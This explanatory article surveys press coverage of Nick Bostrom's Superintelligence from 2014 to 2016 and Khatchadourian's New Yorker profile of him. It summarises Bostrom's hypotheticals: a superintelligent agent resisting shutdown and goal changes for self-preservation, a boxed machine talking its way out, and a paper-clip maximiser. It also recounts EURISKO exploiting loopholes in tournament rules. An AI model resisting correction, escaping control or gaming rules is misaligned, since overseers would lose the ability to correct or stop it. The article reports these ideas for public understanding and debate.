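# Raffi Khatchadourian's "The Doomsday Invention" and press coverage of Nick Bostrom, 2014 to 2016

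## What did Bostrom argue, and why did the press take notice?

"The Doomsday Invention" is Raffi Khatchadourian's long profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, published in *The New Yorker* in November 2015. In his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published the year before, Bostrom had argued that machines much smarter than people could end human history. Between 2014 and 2016, newspapers and magazines reviewed the book, interviewed Bostrom and asked computer scientists for their views, but disagreed about how much weight to give the possibility of extinction.

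Bostrom, a Swede born in 1973, studied philosophy, physics, computational neuroscience and logic, and took his doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000. In a 2002 paper he defined an "existential risk" as one that would destroy humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to support the movement that favours using technology to extend human life and abilities. According to Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae*, he directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford from its founding in 2005 until it closed in April 2024. Its researchers worked on large and unlikely-sounding threats, including engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

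Khatchadourian has been a staff writer at *The New Yorker* since 2008, according to EVN Media Fest's *Raffi Khatchadourian*, and has written on science, art, politics and national security. His best-known profiles before 2015 were of an American propagandist for al-Qaeda and of Julian Assange of WikiLeaks. The Columbia Journalism Review, in *Times's Act Two Profile of Assange* (2010), called the Assange profile "still the definitive read" on its subject.

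### The argument of the book

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) describes the routes that Bostrom's book says might lead to such an intellect: fast software copies of human brains, genetic enhancement, links between brains and computers, large networks of people and machines, and AI proper. Bostrom expects AI to reach superintelligence first. Software has advantages over brains because engineers can copy it, edit it and give it more memory.

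Bostrom also thinks people misjudge differences in intelligence. Following the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he suggests that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. On that scale, a machine as intelligent as the village idiot is already close to Einstein's level.

How fast it would go on from there is the most disputed step. Bostrom treats the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as a ratio:

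growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows is optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. At first, human engineers supply the effort. Beyond what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system does most of the work on itself, so every gain in intelligence also increases the effort. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence while the difficulty stays the same, growth is exponential. If the difficulty rises in proportion as well, growth is linear. An "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by machines that improve their own design, therefore requires the difficulty to stay fairly low as the effort increases. Bostrom does not rule out a slow rise, but he argues that a fast or moderate one deserves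 serious attention, and that a single project might then get far enough ahead to impose its goals on the world.

Brundage reports two objections here. The economist Robin Hanson holds that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many separate modules. On his view, there is no one place to improve it, so no single project could plausibly get far ahead of all the others. The researcher Katja Grace questioned the ratio itself. She used spending on a technology as a stand-in for effort and found surprisingly little evidence that it is closely related to how quickly the technology improves. Hanson's point counts more against a takeover by one machine than against danger from machines in general. Grace's finding would directly weaken the case for an intelligence explosion if it carries over to systems that redesign themselves, though research budgets are a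 rough proxy for effort in that case.

The next part of the argument, about what goals such a machine would have, rests on two claims. The "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A mind as able as Einstein's could logically devote itself to counting blades of grass. The "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to adopt the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost any final goal. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, perfecting one's technology and acquiring resources.

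The two claims are fairly harmless separately, but together they lead to the paper-clip example, which Bostrom (2014) set out in an interview that September, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*. In the example, a superintelligent agent wants as many paper clips as possible to exist. People might switch it off, which would mean fewer paper clips, so it has a reason to get rid of them. Human bodies also contain atoms that it could turn into paper clips. The agent needs no malice to do this, and Bostrom says most possible final goals would have similar implications.

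When asked whether people could simply pull the plug, Bostrom replied that a superintelligent agent would anticipate the attempt and guard against it. He pointed out that gorillas would gain little even if every human had an off-switch on the back of the neck. He thought it pointless to ask whether people should stop building AI, because he saw no chance that they would.

The remaining difficulty is the "control problem", the problem of ensuring that a superintelligent machine does what people want. The machine would follow its instructions literally, even where they failed to capture what people meant. Brundage quotes a grim example from Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at FHI, in which a machine told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Bostrom considers several remedies, such as confining the machine, fitting tripwires that shut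 it down, or building an "oracle" that only answers questions. He finds most of the intuitive remedies surprisingly dangerous, and none of the better ones was close to ready for use in 2014. Because a machine that resists changes to its goals leaves little chance of a second attempt, people have to solve the control problem before the first superintelligence exists.

Bostrom opens the book with a fable that makes this point about order. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl chick and raise it as a servant to defend them and build their nests. Only Scronkfinkle, a fretful one-eyed sparrow, suggests working out how to tame an owl before bringing one home. The others answer that finding an egg will be hard enough and that the taming can wait. Bostrom says that nobody knows how the story ends, and he dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle.

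### Why a small chance of extinction weighs so much

Many people could accept every step above as possible and still rank the danger well below poverty or disease. Bostrom ranks it higher because of a multiplication he set out in an earlier paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

Bostrom begins with the lives that extinction would prevent. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose a project lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, say from 10 per cent to 9.999999 per cent. The probability falls by 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, so the expected gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. This matches Bostrom's own wording, "at least a hundred times the value of a million human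 lives". He calls the estimate conservative because it ignores space settlement and minds that run as software.

The calculation depends on three assumptions that are open to question: that a life that may never begin counts as much as one already under way, that value multiplied by probability is the right guide even when the probability is tiny, and that humanity, having escaped this one danger, will survive for the full billion years. The philosopher Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates of this kind have been too high. His first objection concerns how risk accumulates over time.

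If humanity faced a constant one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction every century, it could expect to last about a thousand centuries, rather than the ten million centuries in a billion years. At a billion lives per century, that makes 10¹² lives instead of 10¹⁶. The same tiny reduction in today's risk would then be worth ten thousand lives instead of a hundred million. That is still a good return on a cheap project, but it no longer outweighs every other cause. The higher figure depends on the risk falling to almost nothing once the present danger has passed.

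In the book, Bostrom argues that building a superintelligence without first solving the control problem would likely end in catastrophe, so his argument there does not depend on minute probabilities. He is deliberately vague about when this might happen. When the interviewer asked how long was left, he answered "Nobody knows" and cited only a survey of experts whose median answer gave even odds of human-level machines by mid-century. The multiplication explains why he would still care if the probability of catastrophe turned out to be small.

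### How the book became news

Oxford University Press published the book in Britain on 3 July 2014. The description reproduced in the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) relies on a comparison that newspaper readers could grasp at once: the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and ours could come to depend in the same way on machines. The *Financial Times* and *The Guardian* both reviewed the book within about two weeks. That was good coverage for a philosopher's book from a university press, but it was limited to the books pages.

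Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, brought Bostrom's book into the news pages when he recommended it on Twitter on 3 August. He added that people needed to be "super careful" with AI, which he thought might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced both this message and a second, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Elon Musk* that users had shared or favourited the first message thousands of times.

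ABC News, in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), reported the story the next day and said the book would reach the United States on 1 September. Many Americans therefore heard of Bostrom through Musk, four weeks before the book was officially on sale there. Some of the argument was lost in the coverage. Musk had written about AI, but Pasick's headline referred to robots, and Bostrom said in September that his concern had "nothing in particular to do with robotics".

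The physicist Stephen Hawking made the next headlines when he said, in an interview that the BBC broadcast on 2 December 2014, that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". His remark was only loosely linked to Bostrom's book, though people often list it among the reactions. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* shows that he was answering a question about the new software he used to speak. He did, however, describe the intelligence explosion, in which a machine takes off on its own and keeps redesigning itself. Rappler, a news site, likened this to the "Terminator" films. Bostrom had argued against that comparison in his September interview, saying that films need a long struggle with human heroes. He thought it far more likely that nothing unusual would happen until everybody was suddenly dead.

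A month later the subject gained some professional respectability. From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, gathered AI researchers, economists and lawyers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a programme devoted mostly to jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI. Bostrom and Musk both spoke on the Sunday afternoon, under the title "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The organising committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, along with Google's director of research and a senior Microsoft scientist, which made the meeting hard to dismiss as a gathering of outsiders.

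The organisers kept reporters out and barred participants from repeating one another's remarks without permission, but the press could write about the open letter that came afterwards. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a call for "robust and beneficial" AI, which is much milder than anything Musk or Hawking had said. The press could also write about the $10 million that Musk, the book's most famous admirer, gave for research on AI safety. Brundage notes that $1.5 million of it was to go to a centre under Bostrom's leadership.

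On 29 March 2015, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates appeared with Musk at the Boao Forum, a business and political conference in China, where Robin Li of the Chinese search company Baidu interviewed them. Musk compared AI to nuclear research, in which releasing the energy is easy and containing it is hard. Gates said he took the risk just as seriously and would "highly recommend" Bostrom's book, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He recommended it again at a US technology conference in June 2016, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read*.

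On its page for the book, the Future of Humanity Institute printed Gates's endorsement above Musk's, from which it cut the line about nuclear weapons.

*Superintelligence* is also often called a "New York Times bestseller", a phrase that Bostrom uses in his curriculum vitae. The claim appears to rest on 17th place in the newspaper's list of best-selling science books for August 2014. That list ranked only science titles, so the placing does not mean that the book outsold those on the general chart. The American publication date was still to come, so the sales may have been of electronic or early copies. Seventeenth place is a respectable result for 352 pages of analytic philosophy, but it is weak evidence of a mass readership, and far more people must have learned of the argument from news stories than from the book.

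In a fundraising appeal, the Future of Humanity Institute said its research had been the topic of more than 1,000 media pieces in 2014, a figure that covers all of the institute's work. Brundage, writing in the summer of 2015, thought much of the coverage had got Bostrom wrong. He had in mind the opinion pieces that tried to refute Musk and Gates by listing what existing AI could not do. Bostrom had granted that machines that could do those things might be decades away, but argued that making them safe could take just as long.

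## How did the first reviewers judge the danger?

Clive Cookson, the science editor of the *Financial Times*, reviewed *Superintelligence* on 13 July 2014, ten days after it came out in Britain. Caspar Henderson reviewed it in *The Guardian* on 17 July, together with a book by the scientist James Lovelock. A week after Musk's tweet, *The Economist* reviewed it under the headline "Clever cogs" (9 August), and Tom Chivers reviewed it in *The Telegraph* (10 August). The book came out in America in September. Ronald Bailey reviewed it there for Reason's libertarian readers in *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, and Angela Chen (2014) explained Bostrom's ideas to readers of *The Chronicle of Higher Education* in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*. Early in 2015 the writer Paul Ford discussed the book in *MIT Technology Review*.

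These seven writers faced four questions that are easy to confuse: whether superintelligence is possible, whether it may come soon, whether it would be dangerous, and whether people should start work on the problem now. A reviewer can consistently answer no to the second question and yes to the others. Bostrom himself declined to say when superintelligence might arrive.

### Who accepted what

Bailey agreed with Bostrom more than the other reviewers did. He thought Bostrom "most likely right" that nobody could switch off a superintelligent machine or change its goals once it was running, and he endorsed Bostrom's description of surviving it as "the essential task of our age". He also explained the control problem at length. Developers can limit what the machine is able to do, for instance by shutting it in a "box", but Bostrom expects it to talk its way out. Or they can choose its goals,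 but a direct instruction may go horribly wrong. A machine told to maximise human pleasure might fill vats with human dopamine circuits and dose them with drugs for ever. Bostrom therefore leans towards an indirect instruction to do what we would have wished the machine to do if we had thought about it long and hard. Bailey traces this idea to Yudkowsky, who calls it "coherent extrapolated volition".

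Bailey took his claim about timing from a survey, apparently the one Bostrom cited in his September interview, and he seems to have misread it. He wrote that about 10 per cent of AI researchers expected human-level machines within ten years. A commenter in *[Link] Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a thread about the review on the forum LessWrong, objected that half of the researchers had given an early date a 10 per cent *probability*. In a group of ten, that would mean five researchers put the chance at one in ten or higher, and possibly none thought it likely. The survey had found something closer to widespread uncertainty than to the confident minority Bailey described.

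Cookson reached a similar conclusion in calmer language. He thought the risk was large enough that society should start thinking now about how to give future machines positive values.

Henderson was less alarmed. He pointed out that even the most sophisticated machines of 2014 were "intelligent in only a limited sense", and that hopes of AI soon overtaking people had first collapsed in the 1960s. He also reported that some of Bostrom's colleagues saw greater threats in nuclear war and in the weapons that nanotechnology and biotechnology might one day make possible. Still, he thought one would be "ill-advised to dismiss the possibility altogether". That seems about right, because the failed forecasts of the 1960s show that people are bad at predicting when this technology will arrive, which is a reason to distrust confident late dates as well as early ones.

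*The Economist*'s reviewer thought the arrival of "a second intelligent species" would change so much that people should think hard about it, even if the prospect seemed "remote", which could mean distant or unlikely. Either way, the reasoning resembles Bostrom's multiplication of 2013, in which large stakes justify effort despite low odds, but the reviewer did not count future lives.

Ford argued at greatest length that the machines were not near. He wrote that nobody had a general-purpose AI or a clear path to one. Siri and Google's driverless cars could both go wrong in unfamiliar situations, and neural networks needed hundreds of thousands of photographs to learn to spot cats and were still much worse at it than a child. He also recalled that funding had dried up once before, when AI research fell far short of its goals. He concluded that the ordinary citizen had "no reason to lose sleep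 over scary robots". But he added that many of the world's largest corporations were spending heavily to make computers more intelligent, that a true AI would give any one of them an enormous advantage, and that they should be working out how to avoid its downsides.

Cosmos' *Do we really need to worry about artificial intelligence?* summarised Ford's article as a "reality check" and called him "more sanguine" than Bostrom. In an interview with the magazine the previous October, Bostrom had said that turning ethics into algorithms would take time and that he wished there was "less of a rush". Ford was describing the machines of 2015, while Bostrom was describing how long the preparation might take, so their views conflict less than the comparison suggests. If superintelligence is *T* years away and making it safe takes *S* years, people can safely wait only while *T* is larger than *S*. Ford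 gave good reasons to think *T* was not small, but neither he nor anyone else offered an estimate of *S*.

Chivers and Chen mainly explained the argument. In the passage that The Philosophers' Magazine quotes from his review, Chivers describes a machine that sets out to calculate pi and ends up turning the solar system into computing material. Chen opened with the paper clip example. She took care to attribute the argument to Bostrom and passed on his complaint that people picture such machines as clever "math nerds" in the hands of a hostile organisation. The one weakness of her account is that she describes the machine as lacking common sense and blames "bad programming", which makes the danger sound like a bug in a stupid program. Bostrom's machine could understand what people meant and would still carry on making paper clips, because its goal gave it no reason to do what they meant.

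The table lists the reviewers' answers. Except for Bailey's and Chen's, the rows are based on other writers' quotations and summaries of the reviews. A dash means there is no answer in those passages.

| Reviewer | Possible? | Soon? | Dangerous? | Start work now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookson, *Financial Times* | Yes | — | Yes | Yes |
| Henderson, *The Guardian* | Would not dismiss it | Doubtful | Perhaps, but some of Bostrom's colleagues feared nuclear war more | — |
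| *The Economist* | Yes, in principle | "Remote" | Far-reaching effects | Yes, "hard thinking" |
| Chivers, *The Telegraph* | — | — | Explains how it could be | — |
| Bailey, Reason | Yes | Even odds by mid-century, on his reading of experts | Yes | Yes |
| Chen, *The Chronicle of Higher Education* | Relays Bostrom | — | Relays Bostrom | — |
| Ford, *MIT Technology Review* | Sees no clear path yet | No | Has potential downsides | Yes, by companies |

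Bailey was alarmed, but even he wrote calmly. None of the seven reviewers, at least on this evidence, denied that such machines were possible or that they would be dangerous. Henderson, Ford and probably *The Economist* were sceptical that the machines were close, but this hardly contradicts Bostrom, who said nobody knew how close they were. Nearly all the reviewers could be called sympathetic, so that label doesn't distinguish them. Four wanted work or serious thought to begin, including two who thought the machines remote, Ford and *The Economist*'s reviewer.

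Musk's tweet does not seem to have frightened the critics either. Cookson wrote before the tweet and was more worried than *The Economist*'s reviewer, who wrote after it.

### Hard to read, or hard to believe?

The most repeated complaint about the book was that it was hard to read. Cookson found that Bostrom's writing "sometimes veers into opaque language", and put this down to his being a philosophy professor. Chivers thought the book rewarding but called it "a damn hard read", and *The Telegraph* put "a hard read" in the headline. Joel Thomas, reviewing it in 2015 for the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, found the style clear and praised Bostrom for avoiding overly technical jargon. Thomas was writing for specialists, which probably explains the difference. The book's difficulty isn't evidence for or against the danger, but the harder the book was to finish,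 the more people would depend on the reviews for their idea of what was in it.

*The Economist* remarked that Bostrom had to spend much of the book on "speculations built upon plausible conjecture". This is a real objection, because a chain of likely steps can be much less likely than any one of them. If an argument has four independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody had reliable ones. But a 41 per cent chance of catastrophe would still be appalling, so the objection lowers confidence in Bostrom's conclusion without much weakening his advice.

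Bailey had two small objections. He thought Bostrom dismissed links between brains and computers too quickly. Bostrom argued that even with a safe connection, the slow natural brain would be the bottleneck. Bailey answered that the machines might do most of the thinking while the brain supplied the values and goals. He undersold this idea, since a system with a human being at its centre would not need anyone to write human values into code, though it would have that particular human's values, which might not be reassuring. He also doubted that rival companies and countries would all accept Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, which he called "a nice sentiment".

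Dan Gordon, who had worked in AI in the 1980s, made a stronger challenge in *Machine Smart*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2015. He accepted that Bostrom had a serious argument, and repeated his figure of some 10⁵⁸ real or virtual future lives, far more than the conservative 10¹⁶ in the 2013 paper. But he could see no path from the software of the day to a general intelligence. The machine learning he knew adjusted the weights in a statistical model until it gave the answers its trainers wanted, such as "yes, this is credit card fraud". IBM's Watson had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but at a showcase in 2014 its demonstration programs were still stuck in what Gordon called a "swamp of endless training and re-training".

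Gordon considered several ways the gap might be closed. Intelligence might emerge once a learning system was big enough. It might need drives, because a machine that badly wanted something would learn from its experience. Or it might depend on something particular to the way brains are organised. Copying a brain might then reproduce it, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had remarked that a simulated thunderstorm does not get anyone wet.

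Ford treated the lack of a known path to machine intelligence as a reason for the public to relax, but Gordon thought it undermined the remedy. If nobody knows what will make a machine intelligent, it is hard to see how anybody can design a governor for its motives in advance. A machine whose intelligence emerged from sheer scale or from its own drives might also discard our moral rules as easily as adults discard Santa Claus. Gordon joked that Bostrom's plan for systematic study amounted to an "Iron Rice Bowl" for philosophers, using the Chinese term for a job for life. He ended with a suggestion of his own, based on Freud's idea that children acquire a conscience while they are impressionable and before they can reason like adults. Perhaps young AIs could acquire one in the same way, which would be imperfect but might let them muddle through.

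Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made the opposite objection. His *Review of SuperIntelligence* (2014) listed among Bostrom's flaws the view that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to build into a machine. If Davis was right, there was much less to worry about. Gordon feared that the control problem might be too hard for early work to help, which would leave plenty to worry about and not much for Bostrom's researchers to do. Both objections weaken Bostrom's case more than any objection about dates.

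### Terrified by the headline

In September 2014 the online magazine Slate published an excerpt from the book under the title "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines". The same text also circulated under the Slate headline "Robots Aren't Out to Get You. You Should Be Terrified of Them Anyway."

The excerpt opens by rejecting two stories. In one, a sufficiently intelligent machine automatically understands and cares about human values. In the other, it wants to wipe people out, from revenge or a built-in desire to survive. Bostrom says that both stories project human feelings onto something alien. We have little reason to expect the machine to share our values, and no reason to think it would value its own survival for its own sake, though it might protect itself as a means to some other goal. "Robots Aren't Out to Get You" is a fair summary of half of the passage, except that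 the passage isn't about robots. The editors told readers to be "terrified", but Bostrom's opening is dry in tone and doesn't ask for that.

Other publications did much the same. Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* opens with the flying cars and fax machines of *Back to the Future Part II* and the difficulty of predicting technology when we don't even know what is possible. Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, an August 2014 interview, gives the threat a time limit, though Bostrom himself would not name a date.

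Reason is an exception. The question in Bailey's headline was whether superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and he answered that they probably would if people failed to prepare. Anyone who read only the headline would have underestimated how worried he was. "Clever cogs" and "a hard read" didn't hint at catastrophe. The most alarming headlines are therefore a poor guide to the reviews as a group, although they were the part that spread most widely.

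### Skynet and laser eyes

The Philosophers' Magazine made fun of all this in a round-up of reviews, which paired *Superintelligence* with *Truly Human Enhancement*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar's book about the limits of improving people. The writer begins with Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and wonders whether super-humans or super-computers would win in a fight. The writer responds to Chivers's account of the paper clips with "S-C-A-R-Y", and jokes that Bostrom must be a robot because Cookson and Chivers both found the book hard going.

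The round-up is a joke and shouldn't be held to the standard of a review. The writer gets Bostrom's main point right, that the machines might not be evil, "just really, really dedicated". But the round-up drew on the same reviews that found the risk worth working on, and its readers got paper clips, jargon and killer robots. Its comments on Bostrom's book don't mention when the machines might arrive or what anyone should do beforehand. It closes with the critic Leonard Fleck's suggestion that philosophers leave such speculation to science fiction writers. Fleck was writing about Agar's book, but a hurried reader could easily take the remark as a verdict on Bostrom.

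The reviewers had supplied much of the material themselves. Bailey began and ended with Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which humanity has banned thinking machines. Gordon started with the golems of the Talmud and moved on to Isaac Asimov. Yale Scientific's *Book Review* (2015) opened in a dimly lit laboratory in 2114, where scientists applaud as the first artificial intelligence comes to life. These are natural ways to introduce a strange subject, but they lead readers to expect a certain kind of story.

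Some readers took up this suggestion in a discussion on the community website MetaFilter, *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat*. The user who started it on 16 September 2014 linked to Slate's excerpt and most of the reviews, and introduced the book as "detailed arguments in support of your fears of Skynet", which is nearly the opposite of what the excerpt says. Many replies were jokes. One user pointed out that chess programs had become superb without killing anybody. Another was more afraid of corporations and political parties, which already pursue goals only loosely related to people's well-being.

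The most technical exchange concerned Bailey's sentence that the leap to superintelligence could take "days, hours, or even seconds". Two users quoted it to attack it. One of them doubted that people who believed it had ever worked on machine learning, because a program that kept trying to improve itself would almost certainly get stuck at a point where no small change helped. A third user replied that nobody had claimed endless improvement, and that a machine able to think as well as its designers but a thousand times faster would be significant enough. Gordon also told his readers that Bostrom meant seconds, hours or days, "not months or years". Bostrom had allowed for slower rises too, so the users who scoffed at the seconds were attacking the most extreme version of his view, which they had taken from Bailey, who agreed with him.

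## How did features, interviews and AI researchers treat the risk in 2015 and 2016?

Most of the book's first reviewers were journalists. In 2015 and 2016, scientists also reviewed it, reporters went to meet Bostrom, and AI researchers began to argue publicly about what people in their field believed.

### Two essays on the book

The neuroscientist Christof Koch discussed *Superintelligence* in a 2015 Scientific American column, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, telling readers they would come away "unsettled, if not downright frightened". He thought machines with an ordinary person's general ability were still far off, but noted that most experts expected them before the end of the century. He knew of no principle that would stop a machine from outthinking everyone alive, and he expected rival governments and companies to keep building smarter ones.

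Koch found it absurd to take for granted Bostrom's more extravagant assumptions, such as that any superintelligence could put an end to asteroid impacts and natural pandemics and would spread through the whole universe. But the danger doesn't depend on these assumptions. Koch himself pointed out that a much more limited program, told to maximise returns on investment by any means, might start a war to profit from the shares it had bet on. As a remedy, he proposed a science of intelligence based on the study of people and their brains, but this would be less useful against a machine whose goals were unlike any human's. The column is an essay without an interview, so Bostrom doesn't reply.

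Edward Moore Geist, a historian working on nuclear security at Stanford, was far harsher. In *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published on 30 July 2015, he wrote that Bostrom was offering "a solution that will not work to a problem that probably does not exist".

He argued from the history of AI that the problem doesn't exist. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell built the General Problem Solver, hoping that a few powerful rules of inference would produce superhuman intelligence. They even tried to make it improve itself. It could solve any fully specified puzzle, but most real problems are hard because nobody has fully specified them. By the 1970s researchers had concluded that a program's power came from the knowledge it contained, and that almost any method of inference was good enough. He argued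 that a machine therefore could not become superintelligent by improving its own reasoning. Adding more knowledge would not be enough either, because mathematicians showed in the 1980s that answering even a simple query could, in the worst case, take exponentially longer as the store of knowledge grew.

In terms of Bostrom's ratio, Geist argued that recalcitrance rises steeply. But the worst-case results apply to human brains too, and some people still think much better than others. The results rule out a perfect reasoner, which Bostrom also considered impossible, but not one that is better than us. Geist was more persuasive when he said that even a brilliant machine would have to run experiments and fail often, which would slow an intelligence explosion.

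Geist supported his claim that the solution wouldn't work with the example of EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could rewrite its own concepts and its rules for finding new rules. In 1981 Lenat entered it in a national wargame tournament in which each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Experienced players laughed at EURISKO's fleet and then lost to it, because it had found a combination of loopholes in the rules. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again the next year with a completely different strategy. But most of its ideas were stupid, and Lenat had to weed them out. It also damaged its own control structure, so he eventually limited how far it could modify itself. Geist concluded that a machine which keeps reinventing its concepts can't keep its goals fixed, and that its goals would probably drift towards survival and reproduction.

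If Geist was right about this, Bostrom's plan to give the machine safe values would fail, but that wouldn't make the machine any safer. Geist's only reassurance is therefore his claim that superintelligence is impossible in practice. EURISKO is also an awkward example for him, because it did what it was told in a way that the people who wrote the rules hadn't imagined, which is roughly what Bostrom feared.

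Geist wanted the money for research like Bostrom's to go to dangers that already existed. He worried about submarine-hunting drones, which could upset the strategic balance between nuclear powers without being intelligent. He didn't interview Bostrom either, but Bostrom addressed objections like this a year later in the *Financial Times*.

### Reporters meet Bostrom

Joel Achenbach of The Washington Post called Bostrom "the world's spookiest philosopher" in a feature that The Week ran in shortened form as *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*. He thought the alarm was "as much a story about media relations" as about technology, and he credited it mostly to Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark had organised an opinion piece with Stephen Hawking and two other scientists, which came out two months before Bostrom's book. They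 wrote that AI might be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and CNBC's headline was "Artificial intelligence could end mankind: Hawking".

Achenbach also quoted two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Daniela Rus, who ran its AI laboratory, said the prospect of runaway machine intelligence "rarely comes up", and described how badly self-driving cars coped with rain, snow and heavy traffic. Her colleague Boris Katz was more worried about "superstupid entities" to which people had given too much power. Because their rules were not fully thought through, he said, a machine would sometimes do the wrong thing, "but not because it wants to kill you". Katz was describing the control problem on a small scale, since Bostrom's paper-clip machine doesn't want to kill anybody either, but Achenbach presented his worry as the opposite of Bostrom's. Bostrom doesn't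 answer Rus or Katz in the article, but says it would be a "huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed superintelligence.

John Thornhill, the *Financial Times*'s innovation editor, gave Bostrom a proper chance to reply when he visited him in Oxford. The best objection in Thornhill (2016), *Artificial intelligence*, published that July, comes from an Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom and didn't want to criticise him publicly. This person said runaway superintelligence "would not even be in the top 10" existential threats, because it was "a second half of the 21st century problem". That date is less sceptical than it sounds, because Thornhill also printed an estimate that gave even odds of human-level machines by 2050. The academic and the optimistic experts therefore had roughly the same decades in mind.

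Bostrom told Thornhill that his critics fell into two camps. Some thought the control problem would be easy or would never arise, and others thought it was impossible to solve, so trying was pointless. Neither camp saw a need to act now. Bostrom believed the problem might be hard but soluble if enough mathematically talented people started work on it early. He said it made sense to do "some of the things" he recommended whether the risk was 1 per cent, 80 per cent or something in between.

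To test this with invented numbers, suppose early research could remove one hundredth of the risk, and count only the seven billion or so people then alive. At a risk of 1 per cent, the expected saving is 0.01 × 0.01 × 7 billion, or 700,000 lives. At 80 per cent it is 56 million. Either figure would justify paying a few dozen researchers. But the second would justify spending eighty times as much, so anyone choosing between work on this risk and work on nuclear weapons still needs to know roughly how big the risk is. And if early research can't help at all, the saving is zero whatever the risk. Bostrom's answer is therefore a good reply to people who think the danger is small, but a much weaker one to people who think his research is futile.

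Bostrom comes across as calmer in Thornhill's article than in Achenbach's. He considered it "premature" to regulate AI research in general, though he saw a role for government in areas such as self-driving cars and surveillance. He had doubts about OpenAI, the new non-profit laboratory that Musk was backing, because he thought publishing everything could help people who meant harm. Thornhill described the control problem as stopping computers from acquiring "a mind of their own", which is not what Bostrom meant by it.

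Tim Adams also interviewed Bostrom in 2016, for *The Observer*. According to the Afflictor blog post *An Inferior Intelligence Will Always Depend On A Superior One*, Adams portrayed him as torn, believing technology might either save humanity or end it. Bostrom expected people to ignore the risk as it crept up on them, and declined the title of prophet, saying he felt "quite ignorant and very confused". The blogger cautioned that attention might move away from immediate crises such as climate change, and that any rules made now would have to be very flexible.

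### What did AI researchers believe?

Achenbach wrote that most full-time AI researchers thought the fears were premature, but gave no count. Other journalists often said the same. In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander complained in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex post, that *Popular Science* and others kept reporting that "genuine" AI researchers weren't worried, citing the same few people. He listed eminent researchers who were worried, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

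A list like that is no better evidence of what most researchers think than the articles were. Alexander had stronger evidence in what the sceptics themselves had said. Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, thought people should design precautions even if an uprising of machines was very unlikely and very far off. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said much the same about small chances and high stakes. Alexander concluded that the two sides agreed nobody should panic or ban AI research, and disagreed mainly about when to start preparing.

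Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher at Duke University, saw more hostility than that when Bostrom addressed a leading AI conference in Phoenix in early 2016. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, which *Prospect* published in edited form that May, Conitzer (2016) reports that some colleagues complained online that the invitation gave Bostrom undeserved credibility. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got a laugh by pointing out that the talk contained no data, though he admitted the subject hardly allowed any. Tom Dietterich, the president of the field's main association, doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion and asked what experiment could test the idea. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said it was as if people had greeted the discovery of DNA's structure by listing ways to abuse it. Conitzer records no replies from Bostrom.

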